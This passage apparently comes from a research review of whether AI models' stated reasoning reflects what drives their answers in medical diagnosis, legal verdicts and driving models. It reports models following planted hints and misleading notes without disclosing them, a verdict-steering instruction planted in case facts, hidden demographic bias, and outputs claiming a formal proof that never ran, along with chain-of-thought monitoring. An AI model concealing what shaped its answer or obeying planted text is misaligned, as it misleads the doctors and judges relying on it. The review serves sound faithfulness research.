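This number is hard to interpret as a rate of unfaithfulness. Two doctors reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were usually right not to change their answers. If a patient's age made no difference to the diagnosis, a rationale that leaves it out hasn't omitted a cause. The 72.9% combines these harmless omissions with real misreadings, such as the one about mountain sickness.

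The 16.6% is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because in those cases the edit changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention the edit. Two models account for about half of this figure. Meditron-7B, a medical model that got only 24% of questions right, changed its answer without mentioning the edit in 52.5% of cases, and a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did so in 35.8%. The average for the other nine models is about 10%.

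Xu and colleagues also edited the reasoning. They cut it short, deleted or reordered steps, changed a decisive word or inserted a neutral sentence, and then had the model continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and for 11 of the 14 models it was within 1.6 points. Editing the reasoning addresses the main weakness of the Afolabi experiment, which left the reasoning unchanged. But the question was still in the prompt, so a model could have solved it again from the beginning. Accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers change, if as many become correct as become incorrect.

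Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the final answer, but they do not claim to have shown that it is unfaithful. Their evidence comes mostly from small models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but stored only those models' answers, so the table above doesn't cover any commercial model.

#### Age and sex

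A patient's age and sex are legitimate evidence for many diagnoses, so a model that changes its answer when they change is not necessarily biased. A faithful rationale should still disclose their effect, because a doctor who doesn't know about it can't judge whether it was justified.

When Xu and colleagues changed the patient's age or sex in MedQA, the set of US licensing exam questions that Afolabi and Bolla also used, the open models' accuracy varied by 1 to 7 points. These average differences are modest, but they could hide serious individual errors. The two doctors examined 75 answers that had changed after an edit to the question. One judged 17% of the changes harmful and the other 33%, and both judged the same 10 harmful. After one demographic change, a model no longer treated a patient with signs of sepsis as urgent. The experiment did not cover race or ethnicity.

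#### Medical images

All these tests used written cases. Xu and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Moll and colleagues on faithfulness in medical models that also take images. Images add a difficulty because a model can describe what a scan typically shows for its chosen diagnosis, whether or not it detected those features in this patient's scan. An experimenter could check by swapping in another patient's scan and keeping the text the same. If the described features didn't change, they probably didn't come from the image.

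### Reasons for rejecting a diagnosis

Suppose a model diagnoses appendicitis and writes that it ruled out a kidney stone because the patient's urine contained no blood. A direct test would change the urine result to show blood and check whether the model reconsidered. No published medical study seems to have tested stated reasons for rejection in this way. The negations in the Xu experiment are similar edits, but the researchers didn't choose them to match the reasons a model had given.

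There is reason to doubt that a model's stated objections to other diagnoses drive its choice. Jiang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 standardised cases. The models did best at the final diagnosis and worst at the earlier stage of listing alternative diagnoses, and they often settled on one diagnosis while others were still possible. A model that settles early could add its objections to the alternatives afterwards. But Rao and colleagues measured the quality of the models' lists and did not test what caused their answers.

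Jiang and colleagues also describe MamaBench, which could be adapted to test this. It contains 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases that differ in one detail, which changes the correct diagnosis. Models tended to keep the diagnosis for the original version. Such pairs avoid the ambiguity in the 72.9% figure, because a model that reads the new detail properly has to change its answer. Researchers could then check whether the rationale gives that detail as the reason.

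A faithfulness test for real patients' records would also have to handle notes and results that build up over years. A later result may overturn an earlier diagnosis, and the model's answer might depend on a note several documents back. Jiang and colleagues found no such test that works on free-text answers.

### Hints and misleading notes

Evidence that medical rationales omit important influences is stronger when the influence comes from outside the patient's data. Afolabi and colleagues added to each of their 100 questions a line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from around 90% to 26%, 20% and 13% respectively.

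A keyword search found no mention of the hint in the rationales from ChatGPT-5 and Gemini. Claude mentioned it in 51 of 100 cases, but was just as likely to follow the hint in those cases. No model, including Claude, mentioned the hint when it pointed to the right answer. So if a rationale doesn't mention a hint, a doctor has little reason to conclude that the model didn't use one.

The high rate of compliance is less alarming because the hint is blunt, and it can be reasonable to trust a user who states the correct answer. But a model that follows the hint should still mention it in its medical argument. The keyword search may have missed some subtle mentions, although the researchers found no errors in a sample they checked by hand.

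The difference between Claude and the other two models may partly reflect which text the researchers read. By default, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produce hidden reasoning before they reply, whereas Claude 4.1 Opus does not. The prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning. These may have been Claude's only reasoning, but the other two models wrote them after hidden reasoning that could have mentioned the hint.

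The position of the answer had little effect. Afolabi and colleagues showed the models three worked examples in which the answer was always B, then a question with a different correct answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of the rationales mentioned the pattern, but this omission was not unfaithful, because the pattern had almost no influence on the answers. Answer positions misled older models much more easily in experiments by Turpin and colleagues, and GPT-4o-mini lost 38.8 points of accuracy when Xu and colleagues shuffled its options.

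#### Seven kinds of hint

*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of hints on seven models, using 1,804 questions. Some hints cited clinical guidelines, some were suggestions from the user, and others highlighted an option or referred to the model's own earlier answer. GPT-4o acknowledged 20% to 30% of the hints that changed its answers. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, acknowledged up to 84%, depending on the kind of hint. On average, models acknowledged fewer than 10% of hints that referred to an earlier answer or came in structured background information.

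GPT-4o was also the most accurate of the seven models without hints, at 82.8%, and QwQ-32B was the least accurate, at 78.2%. Choosing between them on accuracy alone would therefore have meant choosing the model that disclosed less. The difference in disclosure may again come partly from the kind of text each model produces, since QwQ-32B writes long raw reasoning and GPT-4o reasons only in its reply. Ji and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's o4-mini out of the comparison because it often gave no explicit reasoning.

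Their printed definition of faithfulness appears to be mistaken. It is the share of all hinted questions on which the model switches to the suggested answer and acknowledges the hint. A model that never followed a hint would then score zero, and no model could score higher than its rate of switching. QwQ-32B resisted hints better than average, so its score of 84% makes sense only if the researchers divided by the number of switched answers instead.

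#### False findings and bare assertions

Patient records can mislead a model without anyone planting a hint. For example, a doctor may copy a mistaken diagnosis from one progress note to the next until it looks like established history. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared two forms of misleading text on 8,627 questions. One was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. They measured how often each model followed the misleading text and, on a subset of 1,153 questions, how often its reply failed to mention that text.

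| Model | Followed false claim | Followed bare assertion | Reply omitted false claim | Reply omitted bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

All three models followed the bare assertion more often and mentioned it less often in their replies. GPT-5.4 was 71 percentage points more likely to choose the wrong answer when the assertion was attributed to an authority, 53 points when the same assertion had a neutral source, and only 4 points when it came from a patient. Discounting a patient's guess at a diagnosis may be sensible, but this pattern also means that the model is most vulnerable to errors from doctors.

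The last two columns include replies in which the model resisted the misleading text, so an omission doesn't always mean the model concealed an influence. The model had followed the false claim in only 2% to 15% of the replies that didn't mention it, compared with 61% to 88% for the assertion. A reply counts as mentioning the false claim even if it repeats the claim as fact. The doctor can then check the claim against the record but gets no warning that it is doubtful.

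The raw reasoning revealed much more than the replies did, as in Young's experiment. The two models that expose their raw reasoning failed to mention the misleading text there in at most 19% of cases, and gpt-oss-120b in only 2% to 6%.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then measured how much this matters for catching bad answers. They had a weaker model, GPT-4.1-mini, read either the raw reasoning or the reply and estimate whether something other than clinical evidence had steered the answer. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean cases, GPT-4.1-mini caught 46% of the steered answers from gpt-oss-120b's raw reasoning, and 78% when the prompt described what to look for. It never caught more than 32% from the replies. The researchers wrote the description after studying the same data, so 78% is probably optimistic.

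Even a monitor that catches 78% of the diagnoses steered by misleading notes would give a hospital many false alarms if such notes were rare. If they steered 10 of every 1,000 diagnoses, the monitor would catch about 8 of those 10 but would also flag about 50 of the other 990.

Linzmayer and Elhadad also examined 40 cases in which the small DeepSeek model followed the misleading text but its raw reasoning never mentioned it. They cut the reasoning off at various points, attached the first part to a clean copy of the question and had the model finish. The wrong answer typically became more likely than not about a third of the way through the reasoning when the misleading text was a false claim, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion. This suggests that a false claim shapes the argument from early on, while an assertion mostly affects the conclusion. But they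 had no comparable results for untouched reasoning, and models may commit to an answer late anyway.

### Ratings by doctors and laypeople

Afolabi and colleagues also had people rate the three models' answers to 30 real health questions from an online forum. Five doctors scored the answers for accuracy, completeness, logic, urgency and potential harm, and ten laypeople scored them for usefulness, clarity and trustworthiness, all from 1 to 5.

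The doctors gave ChatGPT-5 an average of 4.03 for medical accuracy, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. The gap in completeness scores between ChatGPT-5 and Gemini was larger, at 4.19 to 2.98. The laypeople trusted ChatGPT-5 and Claude almost equally (3.98 and 3.91) and found Gemini the easiest to understand, although the doctors considered it the least accurate. Among ChatGPT-5's answers, those that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to follow.

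The paper describes the doctors' scores as ratings of faithfulness, but they measure soundness and the quality of the advice. The panel was also small, and agreement among the doctors was only moderate. The ratings still show that a layperson may miss differences in quality that matter to a doctor. Someone who can't judge the advice is even less likely to notice that the reasons behind it are missing.

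### Whether reasoning improves clinical answers

Whether chain-of-thought is faithful is a separate question from whether it improves a model's answers. Two studies appear to contradict each other on whether it improves answers, and they report nearly identical percentages for their opposing results. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that most models did worse with chain-of-thought. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) found that it usually reduced hallucinations, meaning false, inconsistent or unsupported statements that could affect a clinical decision.

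| | Study of clinical text | Study of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 95 | 11 |
| Tasks | 87, based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages | 7, on medical reasoning and finding biomedical information |
| Measure | Match with a reference answer | Responses without hallucinations |
| Main result | 86.3% of models scored lower with chain-of-thought | 86.4% of comparisons showed significantly fewer hallucinations with chain-of-thought |
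| Example | GPT-4o fell from 44.2 to 40.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 87.6% to over 97% |

Both results can be true, because many of the tasks in the study of clinical text involve classifying a note, extracting items from it or assigning codes. These tasks require close reading more than long reasoning, which gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that performance losses grew with the length of the reasoning and were smaller for stronger models. Lab abbreviations and numbers were especially common in reasoning that led to wrong answers. Some models, such as DeepSeek-R1, reason regardless of the prompt, so for these the study compared their usual reasoning with what they did when asked to reason more.

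Other results are just as mixed. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) found that reasoning models hallucinated slightly more often than other models (68.7% versus 64.7%), though the two groups also differed in other ways. *Med-HEAL* (2026) reports modest gains for stronger models on questions about hospital discharge summaries, and small losses for some others. Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on nine open models, and the median effect of chain-of-thought was a loss of 0.4 points. The improvement that Savage and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 therefore can't be assumed to hold for other models or tasks.

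None of these figures measures faithfulness, because a model's explanation of its answer can be true or false whether or not the answer is correct. A drop in accuracy when a model is asked to reason can even suggest that it uses its reasoning, because text that had no effect on the answer couldn't make it worse. This is weak evidence, since asking for reasoning also changes the prompt and the format of the reply, which could also lower accuracy. It also concerns the reasoning as a whole, while a doctor needs to know whether the specific findings the model states led to its diagnosis.

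## Whether the cited law drives a model's verdict

A judge's published reasons are part of what makes a ruling lawful, while the presence of appendicitis doesn't depend on what anyone writes about it. The losing side can challenge the judge's reasons on appeal, and other judges may follow them. If the reasons are good, perhaps it doesn't matter what led the judge to the result. By the same argument, a model's rationale would be acceptable if it cited the right law, even if something else led to the verdict.

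### What moved the judge and what justifies the judgment

The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s argued that judges often reach a result first and then look for law to support it. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that after studying a case he would wait for a hunch. Jerome Frank argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like other people, mostly start with a conclusion and reason backwards.

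In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom replied that how a judge arrives at a decision is a separate question from how the judge can justify it. A chemist might think of a molecule's structure in a dream, and other chemists will still accept it if experiments support it. On this view, starting from a hunch doesn't count against a judgment as long as the published reasons support the result.

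This works well when the law determines the answer. Suppose the lease and the statute in the earlier tenancy dispute plainly require the landlord to return the deposit. The tenant should win even if the model favoured her because of her name, and an appeal court that compared the statute with the lease would uphold the ruling.

Courts have long considered more than whether the evidence supports a verdict. In Tumey v. Ohio (1927), a village mayor tried people for alcohol offences and received a fee only when he convicted them. The US Supreme Court overturned Tumey's conviction and held that he had a right to an impartial judge whatever the evidence against him.

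Discrimination law often forbids the reason for a decision rather than the decision itself. In American trials, each side may reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of their race. In Foster v. Chatman (2016), Georgia prosecutors had rejected every Black candidate and given other reasons when challenged. They said they had rejected one woman because she was divorced. Years later, the defence obtained the prosecutors' notes, which had the Black candidates' names highlighted in green. The Supreme Court also noticed that the prosecutors had kept divorced white candidates, so the woman's divorce, though a permissible reason to reject her, was not their real reason.

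Department of Commerce v. New York (2019) is the closest match to an unfaithful rationale. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question from his first days in office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court held that the evidence could have supported the decision, but sent it back because the only reason Ross gave seemed contrived. The Court accepted that officials may have unstated motives, as long as the stated reason is also genuine.

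In all of these cases the law left the decision-maker a choice. Ross could have included the question or left it out, and the prosecutors could have kept or rejected almost anyone. When the law allows several results, a good argument for one of them can't show that the choice was proper. Judges have wide discretion in sentencing, bail and child custody, so Wasserstrom's distinction is a weaker defense of a model's rationale there than in the dispute over the deposit.

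Who makes the decision also matters. A judge who works through a model's draft and independently agrees with it makes the reasons her own. But if she signs the draft without checking it, the factors that produced the model's verdict decide the case, even if the cited law was not among them.

### Swapping the legal authority

*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) separately scores two errors in a rationale: omission, where it leaves out something that influenced the verdict, and false attribution, where it credits something that did not. Separate scores are sensible because a model that credits everything in the file will never omit anything. Ross's explanation was a false attribution. Models can also be poor at identifying what influenced their answers on questions unrelated to law. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B which of several documents would most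 change its decision if removed, and it was right on only 26% of 200 questions.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, looked for false attribution in law. They asked seven open models (8 to 70 billion parameters) to reason step by step, name the legal authority they relied on and give a verdict. Then they replaced the authority, kept the facts the same and asked again.

Sadhu and colleagues give the example of a prisoner whose private medical letters the prison staff read without consent. The model first has to say whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. It then has to say whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A typical model restates the article in its opening sentence each time, and finds a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. Sadhu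 and colleagues count this as a change of verdict. If the model had found a violation both times, it might have been responding to the prisoner's bad treatment rather than to either article.

They ran four versions of this test. Some of what they replaced is only loosely an "authority". The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the rate a perfectly accurate model would have scored, as far as the sample design lets us calculate it.

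| Task | What changed | Verdict changed | With perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a state violated an article of the Convention | The article | 31.0% to 65.5% | Unknown |
| Say whether a US Supreme Court opinion belongs to an area of law | The area | 30.0% to 76.7% | At least 50% |
| Say whether a confidentiality agreement contains an obligation | The obligation | 43.3% to 50.0% | 40% |
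| Choose which of five holdings fits a gap in a US decision (CaseHOLD) | The name of the cited case, to "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% | 0% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs, while their verdicts changed at lower and more variable rates. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. The conclusion is probably right, but most of these rates are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

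The CaseHOLD result is the weakest evidence, though it looks the most damning. Only the name of the case changed, while the rest of the passage and the five possible holdings stayed the same, so a careful lawyer would have given the same correct answer both times. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the name may be redundant.

The contract result has a similar problem, because the overall rate of verdict changes hides the model's errors. Only 12 of the 30 contracts had different correct answers for the two obligations, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict 12 times. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict 13 times, but only 8 of those changes were correct. It missed 4 changes it should have made and made 5 where the answer should have stayed the same.

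#### When the two answers should differ

Two authorities can lead to the same outcome. If the guards had also beaten the prisoner, both articles might be violated, and an unchanged verdict would be correct. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases in which exactly one of the two answers should be yes, so a perfect model would change its verdict every time.

| Model | Human rights | Supreme Court | Contracts |
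|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

These are the most useful figures in the study, and they show poor results. A model that tossed a coin for each verdict would change it half the time, and most of these models changed theirs about that often or less on the court cases.

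But a model that gives the same verdict on both versions has got one of them wrong, so this test largely measures legal knowledge. The model might rule that reading the prisoner's letters violates Article 3 and explain that the practice is degrading. That explanation is legally weak, but it could accurately describe how the model reached its verdict. Showing that the rationale was unfaithful would require comparing the two texts and finding, for instance, that the model gave the same argument twice with a different article number.

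Swapping the article also changes the question. A model could learn that courts rarely find violations of Article 3 and answer no whenever that number appears, without using the article's content. Its verdict in the prisoner's case would still change after the swap, and the model would appear to have applied the law.

Sadhu and colleagues ran two further checks on the human rights cases. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, 14% to 23% of verdicts changed, so some of the effect of a swap is instability. When they replaced the cited authority with an invented one, 10% to 52% of verdicts changed. For both Qwen models, the invented authority changed more verdicts than the real swap did. This is hard to interpret because half of the sampled cases were violations, and a model that correctly found no violation of a non-existent provision would also change about half of its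 verdicts.

The samples were small, at 30 cases per test and 10 to 12 for the contracts in the second table. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 58.6% on Articles 8 and 3, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 41% to 76%. Most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

#### When the verdict settles

The researchers also tried to see when each model made up its mind. At the end of every sentence they decoded the verdict that the model's internal state favoured at that point. If $\ell_i$ is the decoded verdict after sentence $i$ and the reasoning has $n$ sentences, the verdict settles at

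$t^* = \min\{\,i : \ell_j = \ell_n \text{ for every } j \text{ from } i \text{ to } n\,\}$

A model has settled at the earliest sentence after which its decoded verdict never changes. On the human rights cases, no model settled before it had named the article, but the method could hardly have shown otherwise, because the models nearly always named the article in their opening sentence and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence.

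After the verdict had settled, the models named the article again in 20% to 70% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues do not treat this as a measure of whether the model used the article, since a model can draw on earlier text without repeating it. On the Supreme Court opinions, the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, changed its verdict more often than any other model but named the area of law again in only 10% of cases.

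In a separate test, the models usually gave whatever verdict an instruction planted in the case facts told them to give.

The prompt told the models to name an authority and the question supplied one, so they nearly always did, whether their verdict was right or wrong. A correct citation in a model's draft therefore shows a lawyer that the model followed instructions, but it's very weak evidence that the model applied the cited law.

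### Changing a fact that the law makes decisive

A cleaner test keeps the legal question the same and changes a fact, so that the law determines whether the verdict should change. Writing such edits takes legal skill. *PROSE* (2026), which addresses a bias towards guilty verdicts in models that predict judgments, gives rules for them. In a case about stolen goods, an editor could add that the defendant didn't know they were stolen, which removes an element of the offence. Adding that the defendant later did something admirable would not work, because a later event can't undo a completed crime. Edits that should lead to acquittal also expose a model that leans towards "guilty", since it may do well on real cases but will get many of the edited ones wrong.

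*JPO* (2026) applied the idea to 500 criminal cases. Lawyers changed one decisive fact in each case, such as the severity of an injury, the quantity of a drug or the amount of money. The researchers then checked whether the cited article, the charge or the sentence changed in the direction the law requires. They report that their training method made a small model substantially more responsive to these facts, and take this as evidence that the written reasoning drives the prediction.

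It is better evidence that the facts drive the prediction than that the reasoning does, since the facts are still in the prompt and could affect the verdict directly. The reasoning is a particular concern because the model learned from rationales by a second model that had already seen the real judgment, as DeepSeek-R1 had seen the doctors' decisions about the fertility patients. The researchers recognise this risk, and found that constraining the second model to reason forwards from the facts gave more responsive results.

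A test can also check whether a model's rationale changes when the facts do. Jambula's *FACET* (2026) changed facts in American tort cases, which concern compensation for harm, and tested whether the model revised its account of which factors had mattered. According to Sadhu and colleagues, models revised their accounts for moderately standard factors but not for the most standard ones. One possible explanation is that a model will cite the foreseeability of harm in any negligence case because every textbook does.

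Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Textbooks often present negligence as a comparison of costs. If a precaution costs $B$, and without it there is a probability $p$ of a loss $L$, a person who doesn't take the precaution is negligent when

$B < pL$

Arbel ran nearly 10,000 simulated decisions to replicate three published studies of how ordinary people judge what is reasonable in negligence, consent and contract interpretation. On negligence, the models gave more weight to what others usually do than to costs and benefits, as the human subjects had. Suppose that a fence around a pond costs $2,000 and that without it there is a 0.1% chance of an accident causing $5 million in harm. The expected loss is $5,000, so on a cost-benefit test the owner should have built the fence. If none of the neighbours had fenced their ponds,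 a model might find the owner careful for that reason and then write a rationale about the price of fences. Arbel studied the models' decisions, not their stated reasons, so how often this happens is unknown.

### Whether the contract text entails the answer

Lawyers might hope to avoid asking what caused a model's verdict by having the model produce something close to a proof. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Know Your Limits* on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Under their strict standard, a clause $P$ entails a statement $H$ only if it is logically impossible for $P$ to be true and $H$ false, and contradicts $H$ only if they cannot both be true. Everything else is neutral.

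Inferences from contracts often fail this standard even where a lawyer would see no difficulty. One clause lets the recipient use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The claim that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement is strictly neutral, because the agreement might never state the purpose, though many readers would say the claim follows. When the researchers relabelled an existing set of examples by this standard, they moved 71 from entailment to neutral and only 14 the other way. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of labels, which suggests that even trained people find it hard to say what a clause leaves unstated.

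Wang and colleagues had five models translate each clause and statement into formal logic. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas mechanically, then worked out the answer. Separately, they prompted each model to classify its formulas by simulating the solver. The models often reported an entailment or a contradiction when the real solver returned neutral, which the researchers call scope laundering. This happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Qwen's rate drops to 28.6% if cases with invalid code are excluded.

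This is fairly clear unfaithfulness, because the output presents an informal judgement as the result of a formal procedure that never took place. A lawyer who believed it would think the answer needed no further assumptions. Yet the answers were often better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 83.0% of the time when it classified the formulas itself, while the solver was right 74.5% of the time and Claude working from the plain text 63.1%. The solver's accuracy is limited by the quality of the translation, and the models frequently added assumptions that the contract did not contain or wrote code that didn't run.

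Even a valid proof would not show how the model chose its answer, but that may not matter much for a single contract, since anyone can run the solver again. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the strict answer is neutral, the software could show the lawyer the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change it, and she would decide whether to accept them. In the example above, she would only have to decide whether the agreement states the purpose.

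A longer legal analysis is no substitute for such a check. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 predict the outcome of European human rights cases. Its analyses had all the expected parts but little substance. A prompt designed by legal experts produced fuller reasoning but not more accurate predictions. This hints that the extra text had little effect on the predictions, although individual predictions can change while overall accuracy stays level. When other models graded the analyses, their scores agreed only weakly with those of trained human annotators, so a court couldn't safely leave the grading to a model.

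The meaning of "faithful" also varies between papers. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention* (Zhang, Gray and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for legal arguments that contain no invented factors. An argument could meet that standard and still have nothing to do with why the model reached its conclusion.

### Influences that no judgment would cite

When a model has a hidden bias, its stated reasoning omits a factor that influenced its verdict. Experiments on hidden bias are more reliable than experiments that swap the cited authorities, because two cases that differ only in something legally irrelevant should clearly have the same outcome.

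Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, which gave 177,100 versions. They covered 65 kinds of detail, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. They left out crimes for which a detail is legally relevant, such as bribery when they varied the defendant's occupation. Sixteen models then acted as judges. For each detail the researchers estimated

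$\ln(\text{sentence} + 1) = \text{baseline for that case} + \alpha \times \text{detail}$

where the sentence is in months. Since every case has its own baseline, $\alpha$ captures only the effect of the changed detail. A value of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer.

At the 10% significance level, about 10 of 96 comparisons should appear significant by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore tested whether each model had more significant results than chance would explain. In the main experiment, 14 of 15 models did. When sex affected the sentence, models generally treated women more leniently, and they tended to give longer sentences to people with rural household registration. Studies of real courts have found both patterns.

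The models that predicted real sentences more accurately were also more biased, which makes sense if they learned the bias from the judgments. A court therefore can't rely on accuracy to rule out bias. None of the models was very accurate, though, and on average they missed the real sentence by more than five years. Most were small or medium-sized and lacked extended reasoning, so current models may behave differently.

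Hu and colleagues measured the sentences that models handed down but did not examine the models' reasons, so their study can't show how often a rationale would have concealed the bias. Arcuschin and colleagues did examine the reasons in their study of loans, hiring and university admissions, which found that religion affected loan decisions. Nobody seems to have examined both bias and the stated reasons in court decisions.

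Grok 4.1 Fast, one of the models in that study, mentioned people's backgrounds far more often than the other models did. In loan decisions it would note an applicant's background and call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count a dismissal like this as disclosure, so their method doesn't flag the factor as hidden even if it changed the decision. A judge's draft that says the defendant's ethnicity played no part would also go unflagged, and only the paired cases can show whether that denial is true.

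### People rationalise too

Human judges are also influenced by factors that their published judgments don't mention. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) lists findings that attractive defendants received milder outcomes, that asylum judges were less likely to approve a claim just after approving another, and that defendants whose faces looked less trustworthy were more likely to receive a death sentence than life imprisonment.

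The judges may not have known. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned its position, and nearly all denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by naming what would usually cause it, which is also what an onlooker would guess. Human writing contains many such explanations, and a model trained on it could produce similar ones.

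Barez and colleagues don't think it is unfair to demand faithful reasons from a model. Their three replies to that objection, discussed earlier for hospitals, seem to apply differently in a courtroom.

One reply is that institutions can check people's accounts against other evidence, which is how the contrived reasons in the census and jury cases came to light. This doesn't apply well to judges, because courts rarely allow anyone to question a judge about how she reached a decision. A model is easier to examine, because a court could have it decide the same case thousands of times with different defendants and no memory of its earlier decisions, which is impossible with a judge. Testing can also find biases that a model hides. When Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to be biased and to hide it, their automated method caught 34 of 40 biases. The reply is therefore a good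 argument for testing models, but it doesn't show that people's reasons deserve more trust.

The weakest reply for law is that training can teach models, unlike people, to hide their real reasons. Law schools teach students to write the best argument for whichever side they are given, and the legal realists complained that judges keep doing this.

Full access to a model's internal states does not guarantee that researchers can identify what influenced its verdict. Sadhu and colleagues had such access and still could not tell whether the cited article had influenced their models' verdicts.

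No one has ever been able to see what drives a judge's decision, so legal systems limit the damage that any one judge can do. Cases go to different judges, several judges hear the important ones, and a higher court can reverse the result. These protections depend on judges having different biases. If many courts use the same model, its bias will affect all their cases in the same direction, and an appeal court that also uses the model may repeat the error it should correct.

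## Whether a vehicle or robot does what its reasoning says

Unlike a model that drafts legal judgments, a driving model produces movement as well as text, so researchers can compare what it wrote with what the car did. If the reasoning reads "slow down for the cyclist" and the car speeds up, they can see that the text is wrong about the car's behaviour without access to the model's internals. Agreement is weaker evidence that the reasoning is faithful, because the car can slow down for a different reason from the one the model wrote.

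### From camera images to a path

Most of the recent studies test Alpamayo, a family of open driving models from NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an early version. An encoder converts the camera images into tokens that a language model can process alongside words. The language model uses these tokens and a record of the car's recent motion to write a short rationale, such as a plan to stop because the light is red. A smaller network, the path decoder, then generates 64 steps of acceleration and curvature that cover the next 6.4 seconds.

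The whole cycle takes 99 milliseconds on NVIDIA's test hardware, and writing about 40 tokens of reasoning takes up 70 of them.

The path decoder receives the rationale along with the language model's internal states for the images and the recent motion. The images can therefore affect the path without passing through the text, much as a hint can affect an answer directly. The car's motion is an even simpler shortcut, because a car travelling straight at 50 km/h will usually still be doing so three seconds later. Even for the rationale, the decoder receives the internal numbers behind each word, which can carry information that the word doesn't express.

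Other models connect the written reasoning and the path differently. AutoVLA generates its path as a series of movement tokens straight after its reasoning. ORION gives its planner an internal summary instead of the written text, and OmniDrive's planner doesn't depend on the generated reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, warns that when a model generates text and path separately from the same visual features, the text can state that the vehicle will yield to a pedestrian while the path has it fail to yield.

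A decoder still needs information besides the rationale. "Turn right" doesn't specify how sharply the road bends or where the kerb is, so a car that steered by its rationale alone would soon leave the road.

### What an engineer can learn from the log

No one can read a rationale in a tenth of a second, so engineers use rationales to test the car before release or, after a failure, to find out what went wrong.

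Suppose the car from the earlier example, which mistakes a cyclist for a static sign and logs "no obstacles ahead", drives on and hits the cyclist. The log matches the car's path, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. The log would look the same if the system had never detected the cyclist, or if it had recognised the cyclist but the decoder had simply extended the car's previous motion and the language model had produced a stock phrase. These faults need different repairs, and the engineer has to rerun the recording with something changed to tell them apart.

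### Rewriting the reasoning

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether four models' planned paths follow their written reasoning. They let each model write its rationale, edited the text, and had the model plan a path from the edited version with the same images. One edit changed the stated plan from nudging left around a stopped truck to nudging right. Others negated the decision with a fixed template, inserted a decision from another scene, replaced the text with dots or deleted it.

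Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also had the model plan from a paraphrase, and subtracted its effect. If $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two paths, the effect of an edit is

$D(\text{edited}, \text{original}) - D(\text{paraphrased}, \text{original})$

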